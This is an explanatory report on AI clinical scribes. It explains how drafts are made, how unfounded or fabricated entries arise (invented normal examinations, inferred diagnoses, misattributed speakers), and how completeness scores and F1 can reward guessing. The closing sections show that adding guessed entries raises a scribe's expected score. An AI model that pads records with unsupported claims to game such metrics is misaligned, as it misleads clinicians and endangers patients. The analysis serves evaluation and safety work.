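# Completeness Metrics and Fabricated Content in AI Clinical Documentation

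## How an AI scribe produces a note and what the note is used for

An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, is software that turns a recorded medical consultation into a draft clinical note. Clinician and patient talk as usual while a phone or computer in the room records them. The software produces the draft soon after the visit, and the clinician checks, corrects and signs it. Their main appeal is that they save time. US clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, seven of them on administration, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office. In one study the briefing cites, scribes cut documentation time by 20 percent, or two minutes an appointment.

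Developers and buyers judge these drafts partly by how complete they are, meaning how many of the relevant facts they contain, how much of a template they fill, and how well they support a bill. That pressure may also produce entries with no basis in the consultation, depending first on how the software makes a note and what people do with it afterwards.

### From the recording to the signed note

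*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, divides the process into five steps. A microphone captures the conversation. Speech recognition software converts it into a transcript with each speaker labelled. A large language model writes a draft, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the final text goes into the electronic health record.

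In an invented six-minute visit, a 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor about a dry cough that has lasted ten days. She has no fever, thinks she wheezes a little at night, and can climb three flights of stairs before she is out of breath. Last month she started lisinopril for high blood pressure. The doctor listens to her chest, says it sounds clear, explains that lisinopril can cause a cough, and switches her to losartan. The doctor adds that they will get a chest X-ray if the cough has not gone in four weeks.

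The recording limits the information available to the software. If the doctor had listened to the chest without commenting, the audio would contain a few seconds of near silence, with nothing to show whether the chest was clear or wheezy, or whether an examination had taken place at all. A rash or a limp leaves no sound either, so clinicians who want their findings in the draft have to say them aloud.

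Speech recognition adds its own errors. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 simulated consultations and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same recogniser and language model. In one noisy version, the word "don't" dropped out of "I don't see that larger circular rash", so the patient appeared to report the rash. Three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps, and two hours of intense pain became two days. For a patient with an aching ankle, the system added a question about blood in the stool and a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug.

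Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, barely reflects such changes. It divides the number of wrong, missing and inserted words by the number of words spoken, so a lost "don't" counts the same as a lost "um". In this test, mild steady noise raised the rate by only 0.71 percentage points, yet the share of outputs graded unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. The grader was a language model and the patients were actors, so the percentages are weak evidence about any product on sale. The examples are still a fair guide to how a small mishearing can reverse a fact.

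The software can also mislabel who is speaking. If it assigns the woman's remark about wheezing to her doctor, her complaint becomes an examination finding. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*. Labelling is harder in Indian consultations because relatives often speak for the patient and a visit in a busy public clinic lasts about two minutes. The problem also occurs outside India. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), an analysis of feedback from clinicians who use scribes, 9.5% of the safety-related comments were about misidentified speakers.

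Unlike transcribing, drafting requires the language model to select what matters, put it in order and leave the rest out, which O'Kane and colleagues point out takes judgement. Products differ a good deal in their drafts. In one comparison that the review covers, only 35.8% of statements agreed across scribes that had processed the same encounter. A draft of the cough visit might omit the stairs or turn the conditional X-ray into "chest X-ray ordered". It might also add "no chest pain" and "heart sounds normal", phrases common in notes about coughs, although nobody in the room mentioned either. Unfounded entries are those that neither the consultation nor any available record supports. Errors from the earlier steps also carry through, so a draft that accurately follows a faulty transcript can still be wrong about the visit.

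The clinician checks the draft last. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users accountable for the accuracy of whatever enters the record and requires them to check it every time. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians in a Hawaiian medical group who used the scribe Abridge for three months. The clinicians reported editing less than a quarter of the text in 84% of 494 notes, and none of it in 21%. Light editing may mean that the drafts were good or that clinicians read them quickly. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because the clinicians who edited the notes also rated their accuracy.

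The recording and transcript of a visit may be deleted after the note is signed. Abridge deleted the Hawaiian recordings and transcripts after 30 days, and NHS England allows deletion once a professional has signed off the summary, unless the organisation needs the recording longer to monitor the tool. After deletion, the note may be the only account of the visit. GAO lists this as one reason health care providers have difficulty independently assessing the products' accuracy.

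### The parts of a note

Most scribes can arrange a draft in the SOAP layout, whose letters stand for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. StatPearls, an online medical reference work, credits the physician Larry Weed with the idea, which dates back about half a century. A correct note of the cough visit would look something like this:

| Heading | What belongs there | The cough visit |
|---|---|---|
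| Subjective | What the patient reports | Dry cough for ten days, some wheeze at night, no fever; breathless after three flights of stairs; started lisinopril last month |
| Objective | What the clinician observes or measures | Chest clear |
| Assessment | What the clinician thinks is going on | Cough, probably from lisinopril; high blood pressure |
| Plan | Tests, treatment and follow-up | Change lisinopril to losartan; chest X-ray if the cough persists at four weeks |

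The distinction between the first two headings matters to later readers. "Wheeze" under Subjective means the patient noticed it at home, while under Objective it means a clinician heard it, which is stronger evidence of an airway problem.

Two sections of the note consist largely of normal results. The review of systems, under Subjective, records the patient's answers to questions about symptoms in each organ system. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, recognises 14 of these systems. Most answers in most visits are negative, so the section tends to read as a list of symptoms the patient doesn't have, such as "no headache, no abdominal pain, no joint swelling". The physical examination, under Objective, goes through the body in a similar way.

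Such lists are easy to write without questioning or examining the patient. In the invented visit, the doctor asked about very few systems and examined only the chest. A template with a heading for every organ system would leave most headings blank unless a person or software filled them in, and an unchecked "normal" looks the same in the note as a checked one. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two of three commercial scribes had documented physical examinations for telephone consultations.

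### Who reads the note

The next clinician wants to find out quickly what the last one saw, decided and changed. A long note slows this reader down, and a false normal result can mislead them. If the note of the cough visit contains a normal heart examination that never happened, a colleague who hears a murmur six months later may think it is new.

Patients also read their notes and want to recognise the visit they had. In the United Kingdom, they can ask for corrections and for copies of the information held about them, including a scribe's recording and transcript if these still exist.

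The billing office uses the note to justify a claim to the insurer, which wants evidence that the service took place and that the patient needed it. In a malpractice case, a court may have to work out from the note what a clinician did years earlier, because nobody remembers the visit well. An examination missing from the note can then look like one the clinician neglected, which gives clinicians their own reason to prefer a full note. But an entry that turns out to be false can discredit the entries around it.

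### How a note becomes a payment

After a medical visit in the US, medical coders read the note and assign standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services provided. Software that suggests codes to them is already widely used, according to GAO, and newer tools can assign codes without a human coder. If a provider uses both an AI scribe and one of these newer tools, the clinician's signature may be the only human check between the conversation and the insurance claim.

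The code for a visit's level sets the price of the clinician's work, and higher levels are paid more. The fee schedule of the Industrial Commission of Arizona (2026) divides services into broad categories, such as office visits and hospital care, then into subcategories, such as new and established patients, and then into levels, each with its own code. Office visits have five levels for established patients and four for new ones, according to guidance from the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services.

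For most visits, the clinician chooses the billing level based on either the time spent or the difficulty of the medical decisions, which depends on the number and seriousness of the problems, the amount of information the clinician had to weigh, and the risk of the treatment. Changing a prescription drug counts for more than advising rest. Since 2021, office visits have required only as much history and examination as is medically appropriate, so a long list of normal findings no longer raises the level by itself. An extra diagnosis under Assessment still can, if the clinician dealt with it. CMS's *Evaluation & Management Services*, guidance from the agency that runs Medicare, states that the record must support every code on the claim and that billing a higher level than the visit warranted is wrong.

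Diagnosis codes describe what is wrong with the patient. The cough visit would have one code for the cough and one for high blood pressure. The codes help show the insurer why the visit was necessary, and some also affect payment through risk adjustment, which means paying more for sicker patients.

Risk adjustment matters most where an insurer or provider receives a fixed sum to look after a person, regardless of how much care that person needs. Private insurers that run Medicare plans are paid this way. With a single flat rate, a plan would profit from healthy members and lose money on sick ones, so the government multiplies a base rate by a risk score that depends partly on the member's recorded diagnoses. For example, if the base rate were $1,000 a month, a plan would receive $900 for a member with a score of 0.9 and $1,200 for one with a score of 1.2. A chronic illness such as heart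 failure raises the score, though a cough does not change it. A single note that records such an illness can raise the plan's payments for a year.

Under both kinds of code, a fuller note can therefore bring in more money. This can be proper, since a clinician who treats three problems and writes down one is underpaid. GAO expects that scribes and coding tools could raise health care spending if they capture more diagnoses and services than clinicians did before, and warns separately that inaccuracies could lead to overpayment or underpayment. An insurer looking only at the claim cannot tell whether it reflects more complete documentation or an inaccuracy. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's adoption of a scribe, lists increased revenue among the technology's benefits, but a rise in billed levels does not by itself show which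 entries produced it.

### How many clinicians use AI scribes

Adoption figures vary with what the surveys count. GAO reports that 28% of clinicians used AI for documentation or coding in 2026, up from 21% in 2024. The 28% comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Of those who answered the relevant question, 28% said they used AI for "billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes". That wording includes physicians who use AI only for billing codes. It may also miss some scribe users, because a separate item, at 30%, covered discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes. The survey's headline figure of 81% is broader still and includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

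Hospitals report much higher use than the AMA's 28%. In a 2025 national survey of 2,203 hospitals, 73% used AI to document clinical encounters and 45% used it to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors have the tool, which probably explains much of the gap.

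The AMA ran its survey at the start of 2026, and use has probably grown since. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US physicians used some kind of AI every day by November, according to a survey by the physician network Doximity, though this includes searches of the medical literature and other uses besides scribes. In August 2025, 14% of 1,003 British general practitioners surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe. In the Spanish outpatient service described in *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, the share of consultations with a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in the 16 months to December 2025.

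### How much a note contains, and whether it is so

Clinicians short of time leave things out of their notes. In one nursing study cited by O'Kane and colleagues, half of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud were never recorded. AI scribes may help fill these gaps. Notes in the Hawaiian pilot grew by 7% among the heaviest users, and reviewers in several studies rated AI-written notes well for thoroughness and organisation. However, accuracy tended to score lower than organisation, and the review cautions that capturing more of an encounter does not necessarily make a better record.

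Suppose the scribe offers two drafts of the cough visit. The first contains only the few lines in the table above. The second adds a dozen denials of symptoms the doctor never asked about, normal heart and abdomen findings, and a statement that an X-ray has been ordered. Someone counting filled headings would prefer the second draft, even though checking it against the recording would favor the first. A developer who trains a scribe on the number of filled headings, or a hospital that buys one on that basis, may end up with more notes like the second, though this would need to be tested in practice.

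## What makes an entry in a note unfounded

An entry is a single statement in a note that a reader can check on its own, such as one symptom, one dose or one examination finding. It is unfounded if neither the consultation nor any record the writer had supports it. The consultation means the whole visit, including anything the clinician saw, felt or measured that the microphone did not pick up.

What counts as support depends on who is writing. An AI scribe has the recording and sometimes the patient's record, so an entry in its draft needs support from one of those. The clinician who signs the note was in the room and can vouch for findings the software had no access to. An entry that was a guess in the draft can therefore become well founded if the clinician recognises it as something they found, but not if they sign without reading it.

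Unfounded entries are either fabrications or distortions. A fabrication has no source, like "heart sounds normal" in the hypothetical cough visit, where nobody examined the heart. A distortion changes something real, as when the note records that visit's conditional chest X-ray as "chest X-ray ordered".

### An entry can be true and still unfounded

The entry recording a normal heart for the woman with the cough implies that someone listened to her heart, but nobody did. The language model could have written the same words about a patient with a murmur, so the entry gives the next reader no information about this patient. Her heart may well be normal, since most patients her age have normal hearts, and a model that has processed many notes about coughs will often be right when it adds the phrase.

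A note can also be wrong even though it accurately records what the patient said, because patients misremember doses and dates. Interpreters make errors too, so an entry can match the interpreter's English but misreport the patient. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated visits, one AI scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes and another carried 12.

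| | The writer had support | The writer had no support |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Dry cough for ten days", as the patient said | "Heart sounds normal", when nobody listened but the heart is in fact normal |
| **False** | "Started lisinopril last month", as the patient said, when she actually started it in the spring | "Chest X-ray ordered", when the doctor ordered nothing |

Many studies look only for entries that are both undiscussed and inaccurate. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at a Californian health system whether their drafts contained "inaccurate, undiscussed, hallucinated information". The physicians reported it in 41 of 356 notes, including a history of osteoporosis with no supporting evidence and a wrong statement that a patient had diabetes. A physician who follows that wording would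 leave out an undiscussed entry that happened to be accurate, so the count may understate how many notes had unfounded entries.

Other definitions fit more closely. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts clinical information as hallucinated if the reference text neither contains nor entails it. The definition in the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* also starts from missing support, but it covers recommendations that depart from clinical guidelines as well. This confuses whether a recommendation follows guidelines with whether the doctor made it. A doctor may have good reason to depart from a guideline, and a note that records that decision is accurate. If the doctor never made a recommendation, it is unfounded even when it follows the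 guideline.

### Omissions and misplaced statements

Audits of scribes often sort errors into four classes from a patient-safety scheme presented in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues). *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) used these classes to test two commercial products. Medical residents and researchers read aloud to the scribes 11 scripts adapted from real visits, and the residents then checked the 44 resulting drafts for errors.

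| Class | Definition | Example | Errors, product A | Errors, product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out key information | Ear examination that does not give the side | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | Adds inappropriate or irrelevant information | A drug for flare-ups, when the patient had mentioned no recent ones | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | Gives an incorrect response | Contrast dye linked to the wrong test | 4 | 6 |
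| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Technically correct but wrong for the context | Too much about steroid injections that did not matter | 4 | 15 |

Hose and colleagues report 66 errors across 11 visits for one scribe, 83% of them omissions. Those figures match product A's, so the two papers probably describe the same test and should not count as separate evidence.

Fabrications mostly belong under addition and distortions under wrong output, two categories that together make up 20 of the 127 errors. The fit is loose, though, because an addition has to be "inappropriate or irrelevant". In a note about a cough, "no chest pain" is neither, so a reviewer could miss it even if nobody had asked about chest pain.

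An omission adds no claim to a note, so it is not itself an unfounded entry. But it can make a remaining entry unfounded by changing its meaning. For example, dropping "if the cough has not gone in four weeks" from a plan for an X-ray makes a conditional plan definite.

A statement under the wrong heading is unfounded if the heading misstates when something happened, how certain it is or who observed it. Moving "wheeze" from Subjective to Objective, for example, turns the patient's report into an examination finding. A switch to losartan listed under Assessment instead of Plan is misplaced but not unfounded, because the reader still learns that the doctor changed the drug.

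### Six hard cases

The first four cases come from Fox and colleagues, who ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes without giving any of them a patient record.

In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note nevertheless contained a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A doctor can hear over the telephone that a caller is short of breath, but cannot see the caller's skin. The patient had reported the rash in the history, so the entry is a distortion that presents the patient's report as the clinician's observation. "Lungs clear" in the same note would be a fabrication, because it would have no source in the consultation.

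In a consultation about chest pain, the recording missed the patient's answer to a question about allergies, but the draft note listed a definite aspirin allergy. The entry is unfounded because nothing in the recording supports it, even though the patient may have said "aspirin". If the clinician remembers the answer, they can confirm or delete the entry. Otherwise the note should list the allergy status as unknown. The guess could cause harm, because doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks and might withhold it from a patient with this entry in the record.

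Another patient said that a pain had "started yesterday", and the note gave the start as mid-morning on August 9, 2026. Turning "yesterday" into a date is legitimate if the scribe knows the date of the visit, because the calculation has only one answer. In this test the products counted back from the day the researchers played or submitted the old consultations, so the date was an artefact of the set-up. The time of day needs separate support. Vaguer phrases are harder to convert into dates. One scribe turned "last December" into December 2025, although the patient's stated age contradicted that year.

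In the fourth case, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm." The note recorded "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any published category, since the clinician did mention the device and the scribe did not reverse a denial. Under the definition used here it is a distortion, because the clinician withdrew the proposal and the consultation as a whole supports only the brace. A checker that searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and might wrongly pass the entry. The same problem arises when a doctor offers a choice between two antibiotics and the note lists both as prescribed.

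Suppose the doctor in the cough visit listened to the woman's chest and found it clear, but said nothing aloud. If the draft contains "chest clear", the software has guessed, and the draft entry is unfounded even though the examination took place. Once the doctor reads the line and recognises the finding, the entry in the signed note is founded. Someone who audits the signed note against the recording alone cannot tell whether the examination took place.

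The last case is a diagnosis that the patient's drugs imply but nobody mentions. Suppose a patient says she takes metformin, and the draft lists type 2 diabetes. The guess is reasonable because diabetes is the usual reason for taking the drug, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and to people at high risk of diabetes. Her statement supports an entry that she takes metformin, but the diabetes entry is unfounded unless the scribe had a record of the diagnosis or the clinician confirms it.

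### The dispute over inference

Some people who evaluate scribes would disagree with that last verdict. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that counting every unstated claim as a hallucination penalises valid clinical reasoning. They warn that clinicians translate, summarise and interpret when they write notes, and that developers who penalise all of this may end up with notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. The paper comes from the research group of Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

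The researchers used a language model to write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised transcripts. They then scored the notes with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to find errors in another model's output. They first prompted the judge to flag anything not directly stated in the conversation, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%.

Some of those flags were mistakes. The judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and it flagged lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Neither entry added information. Optimising a scribe against this judge would reward the scribe for copying the patient's words.

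The second version of the judge accepted paraphrases, brand names, standard summary phrases and any "medically reasonable inference". It also compared each claim with facts from all parts of the note and used reference material on diseases and drugs. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators reported.

This drop does not show how many of the original flags concerned inference, because the researchers changed the prompt and the reference material together, and the fixes for synonyms and brand names account for some of the difference. Similar averages also do not show that the judge and the humans objected to the same entries, since two reviewers can each flag a tenth of a note without flagging any of the same lines.

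The paper prints one transcript with its note, and the pair shows what the more permissive standard allows. The patient has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug that reduces stomach acid, and orders blood tests and a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor does not name a diagnosis, but under Assessment the note lists "peptic ulcer disease" and "gastroesophageal reflux disease" as though the doctor had diagnosed both.

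Vachhani and colleagues defend the ulcer diagnosis by citing the ibuprofen, the symptoms, the father's ulcers and the *H. pylori* test. These are good reasons to suspect an ulcer, but they do not establish one, and elsewhere the paper describes such diagnoses as "working" or "likely". The printed note omits that qualification. Even a reader who allows the inference should object that the note overstates its certainty.

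Other entries have less behind them:

- The note gives the patient's age as 54, which appears nowhere in the transcript. A chart could have supplied it, but the paper defines the task as writing a note from the transcript.
- It records a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. At half a pack a day, the figure would be 7.5.
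- It describes him as "alert, in no acute distress". The judge accepted this as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs.
- It suggests considering a referral to a specialist and an endoscopy if symptoms persist. The doctor mentioned neither. The judge accepted the referral because guidelines recommend it.

The judge's rules also conflict with one of the paper's examples. The judge must reject any test that the consultation did not mention, yet the paper counts an order for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, among the entries the strict judge wrongly flagged, because the patient had classic symptoms. If the doctor did not order the test, the next clinician may look for a result that does not exist or assume that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

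The paper reports that both judges reject genuine fabrications, and gives a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides as examples. Neither appears in the printed note, so the examples do not show how the permissive judge handles a plausible fabrication in a real draft. Both are also easy to reject. An invented entry that fits the patient's symptoms would be a harder test, because the second prompt accepts that fit as support.

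A note should include the doctor's clinical reasoning, such as a conclusion that a patient probably has an ulcer. But if the software reaches that conclusion and the doctor has not, the note attributes to the doctor a judgement they never made. Allowing the software to infer can therefore add diagnoses to the record that the doctor did not make. Whether the patient's findings would justify such a diagnosis is a separate question, for clinical validation.

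Regulators distinguish between the two in a similar way. According to the TGA, which regulates medical devices in Australia, a scribe that only does administrative work adds no clinical content that the health professional did not explicitly state, while software that suggests diagnoses is likely to be a medical device. In Britain, *MHRA's Ambient voice technology-enabled products (2026)* treats a tool that suggests clinical codes as administrative only if it works from terms that someone said aloud and does not deduce diagnoses from "implicit information". These rules concern what a manufacturer intends a product to do, and the MHRA notes that an unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose. The rules therefore do not settle how to score an individual entry.

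Users told an Australian government review that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified, according to the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners. Scribes can also make bad inferences. One clinician told TechTarget, a technology news outlet, that a scribe recorded her patient as a vegetarian after the patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein.

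The vendor's argument is stronger for other kinds of document. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* makes a similar case about plain-language summaries for people with cancer, which need explanations that the source document lacks. An explanation of what a mutation is makes a general statement about medicine, but "Peptic ulcer disease" under Assessment is a claim about one patient and needs support from that patient's visit or record.

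Fox and colleagues take a third position, holding that neither the strict nor the permissive standard is privileged and that an error rate means little without the method that produced it. In their results, the same model upheld 9.3% of a set of suspected errors when instructed to refute them if it reasonably could, and 79.0% when given a more lenient test for what needed correcting. That difference is a good reason to publish the standard alongside the rate, but it does not make the two standards equally useful for every purpose. Someone who wants to know what the doctor decided needs the inferences marked. An evaluator could label inferences separately, so that "probable ulcer" counts neither as an invention nor as something the doctor said. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, similarly wants notes to separate what a clinician observed, inferred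 and verified.

### What a clinician knows without saying it

Comparing a note strictly with the transcript has a different weakness when a clinician wrote the note. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied 45 rehabilitation sessions and the notes that therapists wrote after them. They split the notes into 862 claims and used five language models to check whether the session's transcript supported each one. They labeled a claim "in-transcript" if at least three models classified it as supported, and "beyond-transcript" otherwise.

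By that test, 475 of the claims, or 55%, were beyond the transcript. The therapists had watched how a patient walked, felt how much help the patient needed to stand, measured a distance, read the chart or formed a judgement, and had no reason to say any of it aloud, so these claims were not invented. The share is uncertain, because all five models agreed on only 381 claims, of which 225 were beyond the transcript. Rehabilitation depends on movement more than most consultations do, so the proportion is probably lower in a visit about blood pressure.

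An auditor with only the transcripts would have classed more than half of these therapists' claims as unsupported. But grading the scribe against the clinician's note penalizes it for omitting a walking distance that nobody said aloud, and for including something the patient said but the therapist chose not to write down.

None of this justifies beyond-transcript content in a draft, because software that had only the transcript had no way to determine how the patient walked. Even so, drafts from one of the models, Qwen3-235B, contained 17.3% of the therapists' beyond-transcript claims, or about 82 of them. Some may have been sound inferences, and the labelling models may have mislabelled others. The drafts also contained 7.6%, or about 17, of the claims that all five labelling models placed beyond the transcript. At least a few of these were probably guesses that happened to agree with the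 therapist, which would make them true but unfounded.

Giving the software more information reduces its need to guess. NHS England notes that some products can also take in health records, and advises organisations to consider training clinicians in what to say aloud while the scribe is recording. A camera can capture things that nobody says, such as the label on a box of tablets, but the resulting note can still be inaccurate. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with video got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and 36 of those errors were incorrect content rather than omissions. It recorded one patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

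### How to class a doubtful entry

A reviewer can work through the following steps, ideally while the recording still exists.

1. Split the sentence into separate claims, and include who observed each thing, when it happened and how certain it was. "Former smoker with a 15 pack-year history" contains one claim about smoking and another about quantity.
2. Check each claim against the whole recording, including anything the speakers later corrected. Accept synonyms, brand names and calculations with only one possible answer. If the claim matches, it is founded, even if the patient turns out to have been mistaken.
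3. If the recording does not support the claim, check the records that the writer actually had. A diagnosis in a chart that the scribe could not open does not support its draft.
4. If neither supports it, class the draft entry as unfounded. It is a distortion if it alters something real and a fabrication if it has no source. Label a plausible diagnosis that nobody made as the software's inference, so that readers can count it separately.
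5. For a signed note, ask the clinician whether they saw, measured or decided the thing in question. If they did, the signed entry is founded, although the draft was still a guess. If the clinician cannot remember and the recording is gone, class the entry as unverifiable.
6. If the claim is founded but under the wrong heading, class it as misplaced only if the heading leaves its meaning unchanged. Otherwise, treat the altered meaning as a new claim and return to step 2.

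## What completeness scores measure and what they reward

After classifying every entry in a note, a reviewer can calculate the note's grounding, or precision, which is the share of entries that the source supports. Completeness, or recall, is the share of required facts that the note includes. It is harder to calculate because someone first has to decide which facts are required. Evaluators do this in different ways, and at least four different measurements are called completeness or thoroughness.

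They can treat the same entry differently. Suppose the draft for the cough visit includes "heart sounds normal", although nobody listened to the woman's heart.

| Measure | What the scorer compares the note with | Effect of adding "heart sounds normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against the transcript | Facts from the recorded conversation | None, because the conversation contains no such fact |
| Recall against a reference note | Facts in a clinician's note of the same visit | Rises if that note includes a stock normal examination |
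| Template coverage | A list of expected headings or fields | Rises if the heading for the heart was empty |
| Thoroughness rating | A reader's idea of a complete note | May rise, especially if the reader does not check the recording |

Adding an entry cannot lower either kind of recall or template coverage. A scribe scored on one of these alone would not be penalized for guessing, so evaluators often combine recall with precision.

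### Recall against the transcript

For this measure, a person or a language model reads the conversation and lists the facts a good note should contain. The length of that list has a large effect on the score. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 consultations and listed the required facts for each, averaging 24.1. A language model that saw only the transcripts listed an average of 42.4. It found 646 of the 650 facts on the human lists it was checked against, so most of the difference was extra material. A note containing 20 of the listed facts would score 83% on a human list of average length and 47% on a machine list of average length.

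The researchers, who work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, then had the model keep only the facts whose absence a competent clinician would consider a deficiency. That still left 32.6 per consultation. A good note can leave out much of what people say during a visit, so a low score against a long list may just mean the note is concise.

Simple recall also gives every fact the same weight. Leaving out a drug allergy lowers the score no more than leaving out the day a cough began. Weighting facts by importance would help, but scorers have to agree on the weights. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to grade the same details, their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric and a different pair of models, kappa rose to 0.66.

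### Recall against a reference note, and the DocLens formulas

Many researchers compare the draft with a note that a clinician wrote or corrected for the same visit. The older of these scores mostly measure overlapping words, so they are poor at catching invented findings. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues at Suki, which sells an AI scribe, added a fabricated normal examination finding to each of 40 reference notes. ROUGE-1, a common word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.016, whereas deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.081.

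Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, count facts instead of words. A language model splits the reference note into single facts and the draft into single entries. An evaluator, usually another language model, then checks each fact against the draft and each entry against the reference. If R is the set of reference facts and O is the set of entries in the draft, the two scores are:

- Recall = (number of facts in R that the draft fully supports) ÷ (number of facts in R)
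- Precision = (number of entries in O that the reference fully supports) ÷ (number of entries in O)

F1 combines them into a single number, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the original DocLens, Xie and colleagues call precision a measure of conciseness, because they assume that the reference contains only what matters. It does not measure grounding in the conversation. A draft loses precision if it includes a symptom that the patient mentioned but the clinician left out of the reference. An invented finding raises precision if it also appears in the reference. DocLens checks grounding with a separate attribution score, for which the draft cites lines of the dialogue and the evaluator checks whether those lines support each statement.

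In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues at Oracle Health AI (2025) use the name DocLens for a version that replaces the reference note with the dialogue, which brings its precision score much closer to a measure of grounding. They multiply F1 by ten and use it as a reward for training a model. The paper describes the precision check in two ways. The formula compares each entry with the dialogue, while the training algorithm compares it with a list of facts extracted from the dialogue. Under the second method, a true entry would count as unsupported if the list omitted it. Anyone comparing two "DocLens" scores needs to know which source the evaluator used.

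Both versions give no credit for partial support, which can favour stock phrases. In one DocLens example, the reference listed no abdominal masses or tenderness. A draft with only "no tenderness" received no credit for that fact. The usual phrase, "no masses or tenderness", would have received full credit even if the doctor had never mentioned masses.

Xie and colleagues found that the DocLens recall score agreed with medical experts' judgement much more closely than word overlap did. The experts took the reference note as given and estimated how much of it each draft covered. Their agreement therefore supports the way DocLens counts facts, but the comparison didn't test whether the reference note was right.

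### How F1 can favour a note with unfounded entries

Suppose a transcript contains 20 facts that belong in the note, and a scribe produces two drafts.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 12 | 24 |
| Supported entries | 12 | 18 |
| Unfounded entries | 0 | 6 |
| Facts missing | 8 | 2 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Note B has the higher F1 even though a quarter of its entries are unfounded. It would still tie with Note A if it had ten unfounded entries. A clinician might prefer either draft. Note A needs eight additions, while Note B needs two additions and six deletions, and the clinician first has to find the entries to delete.

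F1 penalises unfounded entries. A third draft with only Note B's 18 supported entries would score 0.95. Deleting entries known to be unfounded would raise a scribe's score, but that leaves open how the scribe should handle uncertain entries.

The answer is simple if each supported entry matches exactly one fact and no two entries match the same one. Let TP (true positives) be the number of matches, E the number of entries and N the number of facts. Precision is then TP/E, recall is TP/N, and the formula for F1 reduces to:

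- F1 = 2TP ÷ (E + N)

Now add one guess, which has a probability p of matching a fact that the note lacks. The number of entries goes up by one whether or not the guess is right, and the expected number of matches goes up by p:

- Expected F1 = (2TP + 2p) ÷ (E + N + 1)

This is higher than the old score whenever p is greater than TP/(E + N), which is half of F1. For Note A, the break-even probability is 0.375. A correct guess would raise its score from 0.75 to 0.788, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.727. Because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, a guess can raise the expected score even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Note B amounts to Note A plus 12 more entries, half of which match, and that 50% success rate is well above the break-even 37.5%.

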